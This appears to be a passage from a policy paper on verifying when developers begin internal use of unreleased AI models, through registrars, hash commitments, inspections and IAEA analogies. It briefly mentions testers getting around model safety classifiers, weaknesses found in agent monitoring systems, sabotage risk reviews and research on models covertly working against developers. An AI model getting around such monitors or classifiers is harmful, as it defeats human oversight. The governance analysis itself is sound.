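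As written, the notification duty applies before release when the developer intends to sell the model in the EU, because the two weeks are counted from the computation, not the launch. It probably also applies when the developer's staff in the EU use the model for real work, even if the developer never sells it. It probably does not apply if the developer uses the model only outside the EU and has no plan to sell it in the EU. K's developer could therefore avoid the duty by keeping K away from its EU offices and customers.

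The European Commission's draft guidelines of July 2025 count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run, which suggests that developers' duties begin early (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but it will base its own enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, only since 2 August 2026, so how they apply to internal models may stay unsettled for years.

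The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more detailed but applies later. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the act, though Meta declined. Signatories must write model reports with detailed evaluation results and capability descriptions, which would cover much of what a recipient wants to know about K. But Kwon and Casper note that the duty to provide a report depends on "placing a model on the market". For a model that stays in-house, the Commission mainly gets the company's safety framework, a general description of its procedures. Signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it.

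The Commission receives these documents in confidence through an online platform, and a foreign government has no right to see them. Article 78 of the act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. A recipient outside the EU could try to negotiate one. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, with an exception for trade secrets that a developer would surely claim for an unreleased model.

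### Federal review in the United States

Federal officials see unreleased American models before most other outsiders do. Developers show them voluntarily, and the rules are mostly secret.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

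*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the administration had settled the details of its testing framework in August but had not published them. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, wrote that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the government sees a model near the end of its time in-house. If K's first release to partners was on 1 June, the government would get it on 2 May at the earliest, 62 days after staff began using it.

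A developer that never plans to release K has no launch date to count back from, so the 30-day window would never begin. The order lets developers ask whether a model still under development is covered, but does not require them to. A model with exceptional mathematical ability and ordinary hacking skills might not be covered, because the order designates models based on cyber capability.

Access logs from the review could help a recipient. During the review, the model would reportedly sit in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and Axios reported that the developer's employees "would be limited from accessing" it. If the review works this way, the government would hold dated records of who used K during that period. The records would not cover the two months before the review, but they might show whether staff already had projects that depended on K. They would belong to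 the government, which is bound by nondisclosure terms and may itself be the guarantor.

The 30-day review is separate from testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that the three companies had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the centre access to models before public release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. According to the article, the centre has no permanent legal standing, so a later administration could close it without a vote in Congress. CAISI's tests could give the government good evidence of what K can do and show that K existed by a certain date. But the government has told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, so a recipient would depend on officials to pass the findings on.

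It is unclear whether the August framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. If it does, it would threaten the lag guarantee itself as well as the recipient's access to information. The risk is plausible. A Council on Foreign Relations article on the June export-control order mentions a disputed claim that Anthropic provoked the order by sharing a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

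Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites the order of 12 June against Anthropic and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later at the government's request. OpenAI reportedly got the go-ahead for a wider launch on 8 July. If developers feel unable to refuse, officials will see nearly every model before release, which makes the government a better source of evidence than it would be if the review were truly voluntary. They still would not see the models that developers keep for themselves. The recipient also has no legal claim to this evidence, since the June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

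De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could keep its tests classified and still publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it has long done with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. Recipients could then work out which models the government had likely seen. She also describes bills in Congress that would require independent audits or reports to congressional leaders after serious incidents, but none had become law when she wrote in August.

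Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed a White House accord on AI safety, but it is unlikely to fill the gap. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The reported milestones concern how models behave, and none requires a company to disclose which models it has.

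### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper examined AI rules in the EU, California and New York, along with a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that internally deployed models could escape oversight because the rules' scope is unclear, assessments happen at fixed points while models keep changing, and regulators lack the information they need to intervene. Governments have since added rules and powers but have mostly left these gaps open.

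It is still unclear which models these laws cover. New York enacted its amendments without defining "extensively", and nobody has tested in court whether the EU's duties apply to a model used only internally. The federal framework adds to the uncertainty because its threshold for a covered model is classified. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but a recipient cannot. McCandlish's disclosure also suggests that the scope of the two state laws is shrinking in practice, since developers are getting stronger models out of less computation.

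To show the problem with fixed assessments, Kwon and Casper describe a system that a developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed greatly, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it had no duty to disclose them before the next quarterly summary. OpenAI's last two flagship models came out 75 days apart, so one quarterly summary could cover both and every version in between. The federal review is also a single check near launch, and no reported requirement makes a developer resubmit a model that staff keep improving. The EU's code is stronger as written, because signatories must update a model report when capabilities change materially, although the developer decides what counts as material.

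The third gap has narrowed for the federal government. Kwon and Casper described a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to establish its authority over a model but cannot demand that information until it has authority. The federal bill was the clearest example, because officials could have requested code, training data and model weights only from companies they already knew to be covered. CAISI's agreements and the 30-day review now let federal officials see some unreleased models without first establishing authority, because the companies hand them over. New York's filing requirement will identify the companies but not their models.

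A foreign state has gained much less from these changes. Since January, it has learned mainly from what developers chose to publish. The clearest example is Anthropic's chart of 4 December, which gives scores for three unreleased models. No law discussed here required that chart or requires Anthropic to keep publishing such figures.

### What each regime would reveal

The table rates the rules on the facts that a recipient cannot see. The ratings are for a developer that obeys the rules but discloses no more than they require.

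| Rule | Does the model exist? | What can it do? | When did internal use begin? | Who learns, and how soon | Can a foreign state see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: internal-use summary | Perhaps, with no duty to name it | Catastrophic risks only | No | Emergency services office, every three months or on another schedule | No provision for it |
| New York: internal-use summary, from January 2027 | Perhaps, with no duty to name it | Catastrophic risks only | No | Financial services department, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Possibly, at the office's discretion |
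| Both states: incident report | Only after a serious incident | Very little | A latest possible day, if the incident involved internal use | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | California, no; New York, possibly |
| Both states: transparency report | Yes, at release | Partly | No | The public, at release | Yes |
| EU: notification | Yes, if the act covers the model | Size of the training run only | At best an earliest likely day | Commission, within two weeks of the threshold | Only under a confidentiality arrangement |
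| EU: model report under the code | Yes, once on the market | Yes, in detail | No | Commission, at market placement | Only under a confidentiality arrangement |
| US: 30-day review | Yes, if submitted | Yes, mainly cyber | A latest possible day at most | Federal officials, shortly before release | Unknown |
| US: CAISI testing | Yes, if submitted | Yes, for security risks | A latest possible day at most | Commerce Department, before release | Unknown |

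Even someone who held several of these documents could not date K's first use precisely. The EU notice of 29 November would suggest that staff had not started using the finished model before that date. The Californian summary of 28 May, if it mentioned K, would show that they had started by then. Those dates are 180 days apart, the same length as the promised lag.

The Californian and New York summaries come closest to the subject because they cover internal use, but they serve a different purpose from the record a recipient needs. They are meant to inform a regulator whether the developer's use of its models could cause a disaster. The developer can probably satisfy that duty with a short statement that it assessed the risks of internal use during the quarter and found them within its limits. The statement would not have to show how many internal models the developer has, distinguish K from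 an older model, or include the date staff started using K.

A summary might also leave out K innocently, because the developer judged that K added nothing to the risks it had already assessed, even if K was far better than the recipient's model at mathematics or ordinary software engineering. A dated list of models would have to include K because of its abilities, however dangerous the developer thought it was. The recipient could also check the list against other evidence. If the list gave K's start date as 10 April and a staff message from 20 March mentioned working with K, the developer's date would be false, whereas the same message would not contradict a risk summary.

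## Declaring internal models to a third party

No law gives a recipient a dated list of a developer's internal models, but a contract could require the developer to file a formal declaration of which models it has, what they can do and when their use began. The declaration would describe the developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer would not want to send it to the recipient. The parties therefore need a third party, here called the registrar, to hold the declaration and check it.

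### The fields

The closest thing to a template is a table of 15 questions about a developer's internal models, drawn up by Charnock and colleagues. Three of them suit a lag guarantee almost unchanged: how an internal model relates to released ones, how it scores on a few public benchmarks, and what share of internal inference (running models, not training them) goes to internal models. Most of the others concern safeguards and governance, which matter more to a safety regulator than to a state waiting for a model.

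The table has no field for the date of first use. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each deployment had been running, but decided that this mattered less than what the models do and how staff monitor them. That is reasonable for a safety report, but in a lag guarantee the date is the most important entry. The table below adapts their questions, with hypothetical entries for model K.

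| Field | Entry for K | Use to the registrar |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Hash of K's weights, plus its settings | Telling K apart from J and from later versions |
| Relation to released models | New pretraining run, not derived from J | Spotting one model under two names |
| First internal deployment | 1 March, with log entry and safety sign-off | Setting the Start Date |
| Scores on agreed tests | Each score, with the computation used per task | Deciding whether K is a Reference Model |
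| Share of internal computing | 0% in February, 8% in March, 30% in April | Finding use that the list leaves out |
| Planned release | Announcement on 1 June | Seeing whether a public release will satisfy the guarantee |
| Statement of completeness | No other qualifying model is in use | Making an omission a false statement |

A hash identifies a model better than a name does, because a developer can give new weights an old name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a hash is a short string that a known algorithm computes from a file, and that nobody can recover the file from it. If the developer alters one weight in K, the hash changes, so the registrar can tell two versions apart without holding a copy of either. But a trivial edit changes the hash as thoroughly as a month of further training does, so the registrar also needs the field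 on how K relates to other models. If OpenAI filed such an entry, a registrar would know whether GPT-6.2 Astra and the model behind the 722 manuscripts share a pretraining run.

Besides the date of first use, the developer should give the day it began testing the model and the day an outside body first tested it. If the developer began testing model K on 10 January and staff began real work with it on 1 March, the registrar can ask about the 50 days in between.

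Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which forecasters use to track progress towards automating AI research. They admit that both benchmarks are hard to run reliably and that the strongest models may soon reach the maximum scores. A recipient that mainly wants to defend its networks would add tests of cyber skill.

The registrar can use the computing shares to check the list for missing models, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose the developer leaves K out of its April figures and reports that J took 55% of internal inference and older models took 15%. The registrar would ask about the other 30%. The developer could credit K's work to J instead, but J's share would jump in a month for no obvious reason. The developer could also understate the total, so the registrar should get that figure from someone else, such as the cloud company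 that bills for the chips.

The planned release date is probably the field competitors would most like to see. It is also the one the registrar needs least, because K's due date does not depend on what the developer plans to sell. A developer that objects to giving the date could state only whether it plans any release. If it plans none, the registrar knows that the recipient will get K, or its equal, only if the developer delivers it under the contract.

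A senior officer should put their name to the statement that the list of models is complete. Without that statement, a developer that leaves model K off the list has made no false statement about K.

### When to declare, and which models

Charnock and colleagues propose two triggers: a 90-day interval, which is too long for a lag guarantee, and a significant change in internal use, which leaves the developer to judge what is significant. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which also leaves that judgement to the developer.

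Filing before first use removes the need for that judgement. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend, for safety reasons, that developers write a system card before internal deployment and share it with relevant government agencies. A lag guarantee needs only a one-page declaration then, followed by an update on the first day of each month, the date on which the model clause treats a changed model as a new one.

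The list should also include more models than the developer has to deliver. The clause covers models that beat the recipient's best on at least one agreed test, and a developer might misjudge a close case or exploit one. If it has to declare every model in real use that comes near the recipient's best on any test, the registrar can decide the close cases. Maheshwari and colleagues think risk reports can generally focus on a developer's most capable or riskiest model, but a list limited to those models would leave out a specialised variant that mattered to the recipient. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when the developer compiles its inventory.

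### Choosing the registrar

The registrar has to be independent enough for the recipient to believe it, discreet enough for the developer to disclose its models to it, and expert enough to notice a misleading entry. Each of the four obvious candidates fails at least one of these requirements.

| Candidate | Independence | Secrecy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guarantor's own agency | Poor | Strong | Strong |
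| Another state's AI security institute | Fair | Strong, unless it shares findings with allies | Strong |
| Audit firm or private evaluator | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Good, under contract | Auditors know records, evaluators know models |
| International secretariat | Best | Doubtful in developers' eyes | None yet |

For American developers, the guarantor's agency would be CAISI. But CAISI would be judging whether its own government was keeping its promise, and it is part of the department that cut off foreign access in June 2026.

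The UK's AI Security Institute has comparable experience. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave both agencies non-public versions of the classifiers that screen their models' inputs and outputs, and government testers found ways around them. The institute does not answer to the US government, though its access depends on the goodwill of American companies. It could not serve as registrar if Britain were the recipient.

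Different private firms have different parts of the expertise needed. Establishing the day staff began using K means checking logs and sign-offs, much like ordinary auditing, while comparing K with J requires an evaluator. METR has come closest to the second role. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across companies. The developer can decline to renew any such arrangement, so the recipient should have a say in choosing the firm and should pay half its fees.

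An international secretariat would answer to many states, and its secrecy rules could follow those in existing treaties. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (reproduced in Slovenia's ratification law, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Pogodbe o celoviti prepovedi jedrskih poskusov*) allows its organisation to request "only the information and data necessary" for its work. But no such body exists for AI, and developers would worry about staff on loan from rival states.

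The best choice for a guarantee signed soon is probably an auditor and an evaluator that both parties appoint and that work together. The guarantor could still order an American firm to stop reporting, so the contract should set a fixed day for each report. The recipient would then notice if one did not arrive.

### Reporting only whether the lag is met

The recipient can learn whether the developer is keeping its promise without seeing the declaration. On each reporting day t, the registrar takes every declared model with a Start Date of t − 180 or earlier and checks whether the recipient has a model that scores within the Margin of it on every agreed test. If the recipient has such a model for each of them, the registrar reports that the developer is meeting the lag.

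For K, the report of 1 August would be favourable even if the recipient still had only J, because staff would have been using K for only 153 days. By 1 September they would have been using it for 184 days, and the registrar would report a failure if the recipient had not received K or its equal. The recipient would learn nothing about K from these reports until K fell due.

The registrar must answer only that question, not variations of it. Otherwise the recipient could ask whether the developer would pass with a lag of 90 days, then 45 or 135 depending on the answer, and halve the range of possible dates each time. Eight such questions would reveal K's Start Date to the day.

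The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, already reports in much the same way. It collects detailed accounts from each state and publishes a brief conclusion. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. For 61 others with the same agreements, it could say this only of declared material, because it was still evaluating whether those states had undeclared material. It drew no conclusion for 15 states whose agreements follow an outdated text.

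A registrar could adopt those grades and report that the developer is meeting the lag for all its models, meeting it only for the declared models, or failing to meet it, or that the registrar cannot tell. If the registrar reported only that the developer was meeting the lag, readers would not know whether it had searched for undeclared models or had only read the developer's list.

### Developers' objections

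Charnock and colleagues take developers' worries about disclosure seriously. Information about model families could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before release, and figures on computing could expose a company's research strategy. A sudden shift of computing towards internal use might lead rivals to speed up their own automated research. Details of safeguards could help attackers. To address these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose delay, aggregation and tiered access, which suit a lag guarantee to different degrees.

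The register entry is well suited to delayed disclosure. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive facts to auditors and regulators first and to the public later. The developer has reason to hide K's start date from rivals mainly while K is new, and it must deliver K or an equivalent model by 28 August anyway. The registrar could then show the full entry to the recipient, who could compare it with leaks and staff accounts.

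The registrar can use less precise data for some fields, such as computing shares that the developer has rounded to the nearest five percentage points. But it needs the exact start date, because "first quarter" covers 90 days, which is half the promised lag.

Tiers of access provide most of the protection for confidential information, since the registrar sees the entries, the recipient sees only the conclusion and the public sees neither. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors in other industries already handle such material through nondisclosure agreements and secure channels. A thief who broke into the register could not recover a model's weights from its hash, and would find no details of safeguards because the registrar does not need them. The thief would still learn which company had the strongest model. Keeping each developer's file in a separate system would limit the damage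 from a single breach.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish charts of unreleased models in late 2026, which also weakens the trade-secrets objection. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for transparency about internal models, much as Leicht proposes that allies trade power for access.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, partly because a written record could later expose them. This is less convincing for a fixed-lag guarantee, because a developer gains an extra day's lead for each day it moves K's reported start date past the true one. The record helps only if the developer cannot rewrite it.

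### Committing to a record

Cryptography can prevent a declaration from being rewritten. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way for a state to fix the contents of a declaration at the outset and reveal them piece by piece. For K, the basic procedure would be as follows.

1. On 28 February the developer writes K's record, m, which gives the identifier, the scores and a first use on 1 March.
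2. It generates a random value, r, that is 256 bits long.
3. It computes c = H(r ‖ m). The sign ‖ means that r and m are joined end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA3-256. The result, c, is 64 characters long however long the record is.
4. It sends c to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
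5. It gives c and the signed date to the recipient, and keeps m and r.
6. On 28 August it reveals m and r. The recipient computes H(r ‖ m) and checks that the result equals c.

The random value r stops the recipient from working out the record by guessing. If the record held only a name and a date, the recipient could hash ten likely names with each of 365 dates and see which of the 3,650 results matched c. With r included, the recipient would also have to guess a 256-bit number.

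The hash function stops the developer from changing its record later. To claim in August that K's first use was on 10 April, it would need a different record with the same hash. Finding two records that match takes about 2^128 attempts by brute force, far more than any computer can make. Hash functions can be broken, though. Philippe and colleagues note that researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. They suggest combining two functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines an American and a Russian family of hash functions, so neither side has to trust the other's.

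A developer with many models would want to open one record without opening the rest. Philippe and colleagues arrange the commitments in a tree, hashing them together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left at the top. The declaring party publishes only that top hash. In their design for North Korea, each of about 151,200 points on a map grid has its own place at the bottom of the tree, and most of the commitments there record that the point is empty. If the United States suspected a site, North Korea could prove whether the declaration included it without revealing any other site.

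The same design would work with days instead of map points. Each month's tree would have a place for every day, holding either the record of any model first used that day or a statement that there was none. Opening one day takes five other hashes, since 2^5 = 32 places are enough for the longest month. If a leaked message dated 20 March mentioned a new model, the registrar could ask the developer to open every day up to that date. The developer would have to produce a record or admit that it had none.

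A developer could also cheat by lodging several commitments with different dates for K and later opening the most convenient one. The warhead proposal chains its commitments together, and if each of K's commitments included the hash of the one before, the developer could not drop any without detection. A second way to cheat would be to prepare a record long before the date it appears to describe. Philippe and colleagues address this by adding a random number from an outside party, which proves that the commitment was made after the number existed. If the recipient issued a new number every morning, the number and the timestamp would together show the day the developer wrote the record.

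The warhead proposal also includes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data meet a condition without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that it had delivered an equivalent of every committed model older than 180 days. Such a proof could replace the registrar's monthly conclusion if the parties could not agree on a registrar, but it would cover only the models the developer had recorded.

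### Only registered models may run

These checks don't reveal when staff began using K. Suppose they begin on 1 March, but the developer writes its record on 10 April and claims that use starts that day. Every check succeeds, because the hash matches, the timestamp is genuine and the record contains the recipient's number for 10 April. Yet the recipient gets K 40 days late. A timestamp is a good defence against someone who claims an earlier date than the true one, such as an inventor who backdates a notebook. But a developer under a lag guarantee gains by claiming a later date, which it can do by registering late.

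The register still needs a rule that the developer may run only registered models. If K could not run until it was registered, a developer that waited until 10 April to register it would lose 40 days of K's help, as much time as it gained by the delay.

A promise to obey the rule is no easier to check than a promise about the date, so the machines have to enforce it. Many computers already have a simpler version, secure boot, which lets them start only with software signed by a trusted authority. A data centre could apply the same idea to models. Before its chips loaded a set of weights, the system would compute their hash and refuse to run them if the hash was not on the register.

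Training complicates this because it changes the weights at every step, and nobody could register each version. The developer would instead register the training run and let its checkpoints run for testing. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would similarly require its authorities to approve and monitor every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Recognising K's weights also doesn't show whether an engineer is testing K or relying on it. It would establish the earliest day K could have done real work, but the registrar would still have to judge when the testing ended.

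K could also run on machines outside the system. Scher and colleagues propose banning clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips (a common data-centre model from Nvidia) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen might still be enough to run one copy of a large model for a few people, though not for a whole company. Chips that resist tampering and report their own use are still under development, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Few companies would accept that in return for a customer's promise not to build its own models. A less intrusive version would record the hash of every model loaded without blocking any. This would expose a late registration afterwards if someone from outside could inspect the records (see the next section).

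### North Korea's declaration of 1992

Inspectors have previously faced a false declaration with a wrong date. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and was supposed to accept IAEA inspections within 18 months. It did so nearly five years late, in April 1992, according to Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. On 4 May it sent the agency an initial report of its nuclear material.

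North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a nuclear weapon, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. It also seemed unusually open. Its foreign minister said the International Atomic Energy Agency could "see anything it likes", including facilities missing from the country's initial report, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

Inspectors in North Korea wiped samples from the inside of the sealed boxes in which workers had handled freshly separated plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a little under 5% a year. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated separation campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991 (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*). The plutonium in the waste also had a different composition from the plutonium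 that North Korea had presented, which suggested that workers had processed other fuel rods too.

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration (whether what it lists is true) and its completeness (whether it lists everything). While checking the correctness of an entry about a declared building, the inspectors found evidence that the declaration was incomplete. The same could happen with AI models, for instance if an auditor checking J's entry found code from March that J was not capable of writing.

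North Korea replied that old waste from 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, but it produced few operating records. American satellite photographs showed two disguised sites near the plant that appeared to be waste stores. At one, earth now covered the lower floor of a two-storey building. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992 and seen one storey under military control. When the IAEA asked to examine the floor below, North Korea refused. It said that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on third-party information, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

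The agency formally demanded a special inspection, and on 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found that North Korea was not complying with its agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The agency had not proved that any had, and it could not say whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright thought 6 to 13 kilograms possible, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors lost the chance to reconstruct the fuel's history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002), the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

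A recipient could easily end up in the same position, because a leaked staff message can prove a declared start date false without establishing the true one. Weights also don't change with age as plutonium does, so K contains no equivalent of americium that could be used to date it. The closest substitute is the dated record of K's work in the company's code and logs, which the developer keeps.

### What the Additional Protocol added

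In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can sign. In the North Korean case, the board had already upheld the agency's right to look for undeclared material. But the agency's only way to enforce that right was the special inspection, which Fischer calls "very confrontational". The protocol made questions about whether a state's declaration was complete more routine.

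States that sign an Additional Protocol to their IAEA safeguards agreement declare much more than their nuclear material. They report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no such material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that they supply their general plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may take environmental samples beyond declared sites. The protocol forbids them to check everything "mechanistically or systematically", as quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from PNNL, a US government laboratory. They choose places selectively, to make sure that nothing undeclared is there.

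A declaration of AI models could cover earlier stages in the same way. Besides models in use, the developer would list its large training runs, its main computing contracts and any models it had shelved. K's pretraining ended on 1 December, so if the registrar had that entry and had seen no sign of a new model by March, it would ask what had happened to the run. The contract should also say that the registrar may act on information from anyone, including other governments and the developer's staff, because North Korea cited the lack of such a rule as a reason to refuse.

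Establishing completeness is still slow under the protocol. By 30 June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025). But for 2025 the agency reached its stronger conclusion, which covers undeclared material, for only 75 of the states with both a full agreement and a protocol. It was still evaluating 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). An AI registrar would start with no experience and would be tracking models that developers replace every few months, so for its first year or more it could probably vouch only for the models on the list.

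## Inspecting a developer to check its declarations

A registrar that only reads a declaration can spot contradictions in it but is unlikely to find a model the developer left out. An inspector has to visit the developer and compare the declaration with records the company keeps for its own purposes, such as job logs and electricity bills. If K's developer declared a first use on 10 April instead of 1 March, the inspector would look for traces of K in the 40 days between.

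### What an inspector would compare

The log of a data centre's job scheduler, which assigns work to chips, normally shows when each job started and ended, how many chips it used and which account submitted it. Training and everyday use look different in the log, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while staff requests rise and fall with the working day. If the log shows that a new service began answering requests from the company's coding tool on 1 March, a declaration that internal use began later is probably false. But the developer chooses the labels, so it could run K under J's name or list K's work as an evaluation. The inspector should therefore ask which weights each job loaded and compare their hashes with the declared ones.

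A model registry is a developer's internal catalogue of saved models, with a date and an owner for each version. Inspectors can compare it with the declaration, since every model in real use should appear in both. The comparison fails if engineers keep a copy of the weights elsewhere, or if the names do not match. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November study of Anthropic refers to three unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic uses other codenames internally. An inspector who knows only a model's alias cannot search a log for it.

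The article also dates the end of training to July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3 and September to October for Model 4. A chart Kaplan published in December also included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. If they are the same three, the two sources' dates for the oldest and the newest differ by about a month, perhaps because Kaplan counted from a later step than the end of training. A month is a sixth of a 180-day lag, and a registrar could settle the question only by seeing the registry entries.

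Access records show who had permission to use K and from when. They help separate testing from real work, because evaluators need a new model early, while product engineers need it only once they plan to rely on it. If 40 evaluators had access in February and 900 engineers got it on 1 March, the inspector has good reason to doubt a declared date later than that. These records can miss automated use, since hundreds of people's agents may reach K through one shared account.

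Records of total computing and power use are harder for the developer to alter, because a cloud company or grid operator also holds them. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each draw 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.3 when idle, ignoring cooling. The developer's schedule shows 80,000 busy chips, so the site should draw 86 megawatts, with 80 for the busy chips and 6 for the idle ones. If the meter reads 97 megawatts, the extra 11 would be enough to keep about 15,700 of the supposedly idle chips busy.

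Power monitoring would probably expose an undeclared training run, but it could easily miss undeclared use. Running K for a small team on 500 chips would add 0.35 megawatts, or 0.4% of the site's load, which would be too small to distinguish from daily variation. If the developer moved its staff from J to K on the same chips, the total might not change. Scher and colleagues recommend power monitoring for a different purpose, finding undeclared chips. They would combine it with supply-chain tracking, intelligence work and challenge inspections, which are visits that one party can demand when it suspects another.

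Interviews help the inspector interpret the records. An engineer can explain whether a job labelled "evaluation" produced code that the company kept. Staff can also supply rough dates without naming a model. According to the Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in METR's polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. An inspector could ask people which week their estimate jumped. Interviews are much less useful if the company picks the staff or sits in on the conversation, and people often misremember dates by weeks.

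To make the records match a false date for K, the developer would have to change the scheduler's log, the access list, its code history and perhaps the cloud company's records. Hiding K from the start by running it under J's name on J's chips would work better, though an unfamiliar hash could still reveal it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims, which outsiders then try to verify or falsify. Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, but its method would also suit a lag guarantee. The developer would claim that staff use no undeclared model for real work and that every declared start date is correct. A single contrary log entry could disprove either claim, though finding none would only make the claim more likely.

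### What outsiders have been allowed to see

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models since October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. In March METR (2026) also had the unredacted text of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But a reviewer who starts from a company's report, much like a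 registrar reading a declaration, can find a weak argument about K and still not learn that another model exists.

METR has examined systems as well as documents. One of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. An inspector checking the lag would rely on some of the same systems, since they record what agents do, so weaknesses in them could make the inspector's evidence less reliable.

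METR had wider access in its 11-week study of Anthropic's rate of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by McCandlish that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. A registrar would need much the same data to decide whether K is better than the recipient's model.

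The publication terms would suit a registrar less well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove material that could "accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers got METR's conclusions and the months when training ended, but a recipient guaranteed access after a 180-day lag needs to know the day on which use began.

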